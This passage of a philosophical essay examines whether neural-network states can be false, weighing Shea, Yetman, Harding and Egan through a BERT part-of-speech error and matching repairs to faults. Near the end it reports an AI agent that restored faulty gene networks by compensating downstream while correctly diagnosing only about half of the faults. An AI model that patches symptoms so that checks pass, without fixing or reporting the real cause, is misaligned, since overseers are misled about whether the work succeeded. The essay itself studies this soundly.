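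Falsehoods are easier to see when a model writes out its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 study, altered single reasoning steps and checked whether the error carried through to the answer. It did in 33.5% of cases when the altered step was a quarter of the way through, and in 22.5% when it was three-quarters of the way through. The rates differ partly because an early error has more steps after it. The rate was 19.7% with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more.

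In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a stronger model found 3,197 errors in failed attempts by two other models at difficult questions and proposed a minimal correction for each. Across 2,478 valid comparisons, continuing from the corrected step raised accuracy by an average of 3.79 percentage points over continuing without help. In 329 attempts where the researchers compared where to make the correction, correcting the earliest error gave the highest accuracy. We would expect this if early errors cause later ones. But the errors were sentences that the models had written and could reread, so the results don't show that false internal states spread in the same way.

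None of these experiments carries out the full test, which would be to correct a false state that the network itself produced and check which later states become true and which stay the same. The results show that early changes often matter and that networks often compensate for them. They don't show whether internal errors spread according to their content, as Shea predicts.

### Yetman's maps

Yetman agrees that representations help to explain behaviour, but denies that correct ones explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Someone who navigates with an accurate map of Toronto but lines up its compass rose the wrong way round will reliably go wrong, and the accurate map is part of the reason. If representations had to produce success, we would have to say that this person has a map when using it normally but not when using it backwards, which Yetman calls ad hoc and obviously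 false.

A map that is right only about the highways is mostly wrong, yet it serves a highway driver perfectly well. Yetman concludes that "representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything". Criteria for representation therefore need not include the possibility of error. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, even though nobody can know something false.

Harding's framework can account for the highway case because she judges a representation relative to a task. The parts of the map that the driver uses on the highway are correct, and they explain the driver's success.

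Yetman anticipates this reply and thinks it gives up too much. Having a map of Toronto should help to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If every trip is a separate task, we lose that general explanation. But under Harding's definition, a task can contain many inputs, so a researcher can choose all trips in the city as the task. The map is then partly wrong, which explains why the driver succeeds on some trips and fails on others. This answers the objection about generality, although the researcher still has to choose the task.

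The backwards compass is harder for Harding's reply, because the task is the same whichever way the person holds the map. Here it helps to look at the whole procedure, as Shea does. On his account, a state helps to explain success through its place in an algorithm, so we would expect the result to depend on both the map and how the person uses it:

| | Normal use | Compass reversed |
|---|---|---|
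| Accurate map | Arrives | Goes the wrong way |
| Map with every direction reversed | Goes the wrong way | Arrives |

Yetman is right that neither the map nor the procedure explains the result alone, but this is true of most causes. A key opens a door only if it fits the lock, and we still explain why someone can't get in by saying that they have the wrong key. The table also shows why it is worth asking whether the map is accurate, since the traveller can go wrong in two ways and an accurate map helps in only one of them.

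Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, rely on the same contrast. Alice waits for a bus to her university, not knowing that the company cancelled the service the day before. Her way of choosing what to do is sound, but her information is wrong. If we couldn't say that she has a false belief, we might have to call her irrational for waiting. They extend the argument to unconscious processes that learn from mistakes, where success increases as an internal model becomes more accurate. They accept that inaccuracy explains a failure only when no other factor does and the agent can act on what it represents.

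The contrast applies even if a network isn't rational. BERT's case is like Alice's if its later layers would have accepted the waltz sentence had the vector correctly marked a noun. If they would still have rejected it, the case is like that of the traveller with the reversed compass.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's misrepresentation criterion, which requires that a state could be in error, redundant for its own purposes, because a model that represents the truth of claims could always assign a claim the wrong truth value. That is correct once we have settled what the state represents, but information and use alone don't settle it, because of the disjunction problem. The criterion helps by ruling out contents on which a state could never be wrong. Yetman's point about knowledge doesn't change this, because a state that counts as knowledge could have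 been false if the world had been different.

### Content as a gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Egan accepts that scientists have good reasons to describe internal states by what they represent, but she thinks these descriptions are not part of the explanation proper. One of her examples is a mechanism in early vision that calculates how sharply light intensity changes across an image. Its mathematical description would be the same in any environment. In ours, sharp changes usually mark the edges of objects, so scientists say the mechanism represents edges.

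Egan imagines a planet where light behaves differently, so that the states of a mechanism identical to the one we use to see edges correlate with shadows instead. A textbook for readers on both planets would have to say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. This would not satisfy readers who want to know how they see edges. Egan concludes that readers' interests determine which content the theorist assigns, and she calls such contents a "gloss" on the theory.

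Error is also part of the gloss. In poor light, the mechanism may respond to a shadow as it normally does to an edge. It still calculates the same mathematical function, but doing so then doesn't help the animal see what is there. We say the mechanism misrepresents the shadow because we are trying to explain how the animal sees.

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, applies this view to Shea's account. She agrees that a factorized explanation misses patterns, but argues that we can describe them without mentioning content. Saying that an internal state correlates with a condition in the world and leads to a certain outcome groups the cases just as well. On her view, "represents" is a convenient shorthand for such facts. She also argues that Shea can choose between "small dark thing" and "nutritious flying object" as the content of the frog's state only by preferring the simpler explanation,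 and that this preference is a fact about theorists rather than the frog.

Shea had already replied to both points. He holds that whether one thing explains another is an objective matter. He also thinks that anyone who accepts that correlation, function and internal processing combine as he describes, and that together they explain success and failure, can dispute only the label "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, because these facts explain success and failure without any added content.

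Egan can accept the following account of BERT's error. The vector for "waltzes" was of a kind that normally goes with verbs, but the word was a noun. Later layers responded as they normally do to verbs, and BERT's verdict differed from the linguists'. This account supports the same interventions as the misrepresentation explanation, and the same predictions about how the error will spread. But on Egan's view there is no further fact, independent of our interests, that the vector was false.

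An engineer who has chosen a task loses little by this, because Harding's stipulated task already makes error depend on a choice. The loss is greater for someone who hopes to learn from the network itself which of its states are mistakes, or which of two nearly equivalent algorithms it is failing to follow. But the rewritten explanation still includes what the vector normally correlates with and what the word really was, and neither fact is in the layer-by-layer arithmetic for this one sentence. Shea and Egan therefore agree on most of what an explanation of the error should contain.

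### Matching the repair to the fault

These facts matter in practice because different faults need different repairs:

| State for "waltzes" | Repair that should help | Repair that should not |
|---|---|---|
| False: it marks a verb | Correct the vector, or train the encoder on plural nouns that look like verbs | Training later layers to ignore part of speech, which would spoil other verdicts |
| Missing: nothing marks part of speech | Train the encoder to detect part of speech, or supply it in the input | Editing the vector along a part-of-speech direction, since there is none |
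| Unused: it marks a noun, but later layers ignore it | Train the later layers | Moving the vector further towards "noun" |

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether a claim concerns how a representation forms or how the network uses it. This distinction separates a missing state from an unused one, but researchers also have to check the particular input to identify a false state.

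In Laubrock's study of a failure of use, further training improved the answers of models that had represented the truth of negated statements without using it. To locate the improvement, Laubrock swapped internal states between versions of a model from before and after training. From the middle layers onwards, the states at positions after the statement accounted for the improvement, and the states of the statement itself did not. In earlier layers the statement's own states also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. The training had therefore mostly, but not only, changed how the models used what they represented.

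A repair of this kind can work for some kinds of text and fail for others. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a model's training data, each asking whether a person or an AI had written a news text. Probe results on the texts changed little, but the model's answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries and became systematically wrong for chat messages. The model seems to have learned to rely on a signal that indicates AI authorship in news but human authorship in chats.

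Even a correct diagnosis doesn't always identify the best repair. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) sorted the failures of AI agents by cause, such as not recalling a fact or acting on the wrong document, and found that the cause only partly predicted which intervention would help. In the study of typing errors, the researchers trained small additional components to repair the damage the errors caused. Placing these components in the early layers that the diagnostic measures identified did more harm than good, because a change there disturbed every later layer, including processing that had worked well on prompts without errors.

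A successful repair also does not show that the diagnosis was right. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) asked AI agents to restore faulty gene networks to their healthy state and to identify the fault. At medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks but correctly diagnosed only 55%. An agent could restore a network by changing a gene downstream of the fault, which compensated for the fault without removing it.

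The same could happen in the system that tracks coloured surfaces. When it codes two red patches as green, it reports half the true speed for the green surface. An engineer who doubled that speed at the last stage would get the right answer for this picture. On the next picture, if the system coded every colour correctly, it would report twice the green surface's true speed.
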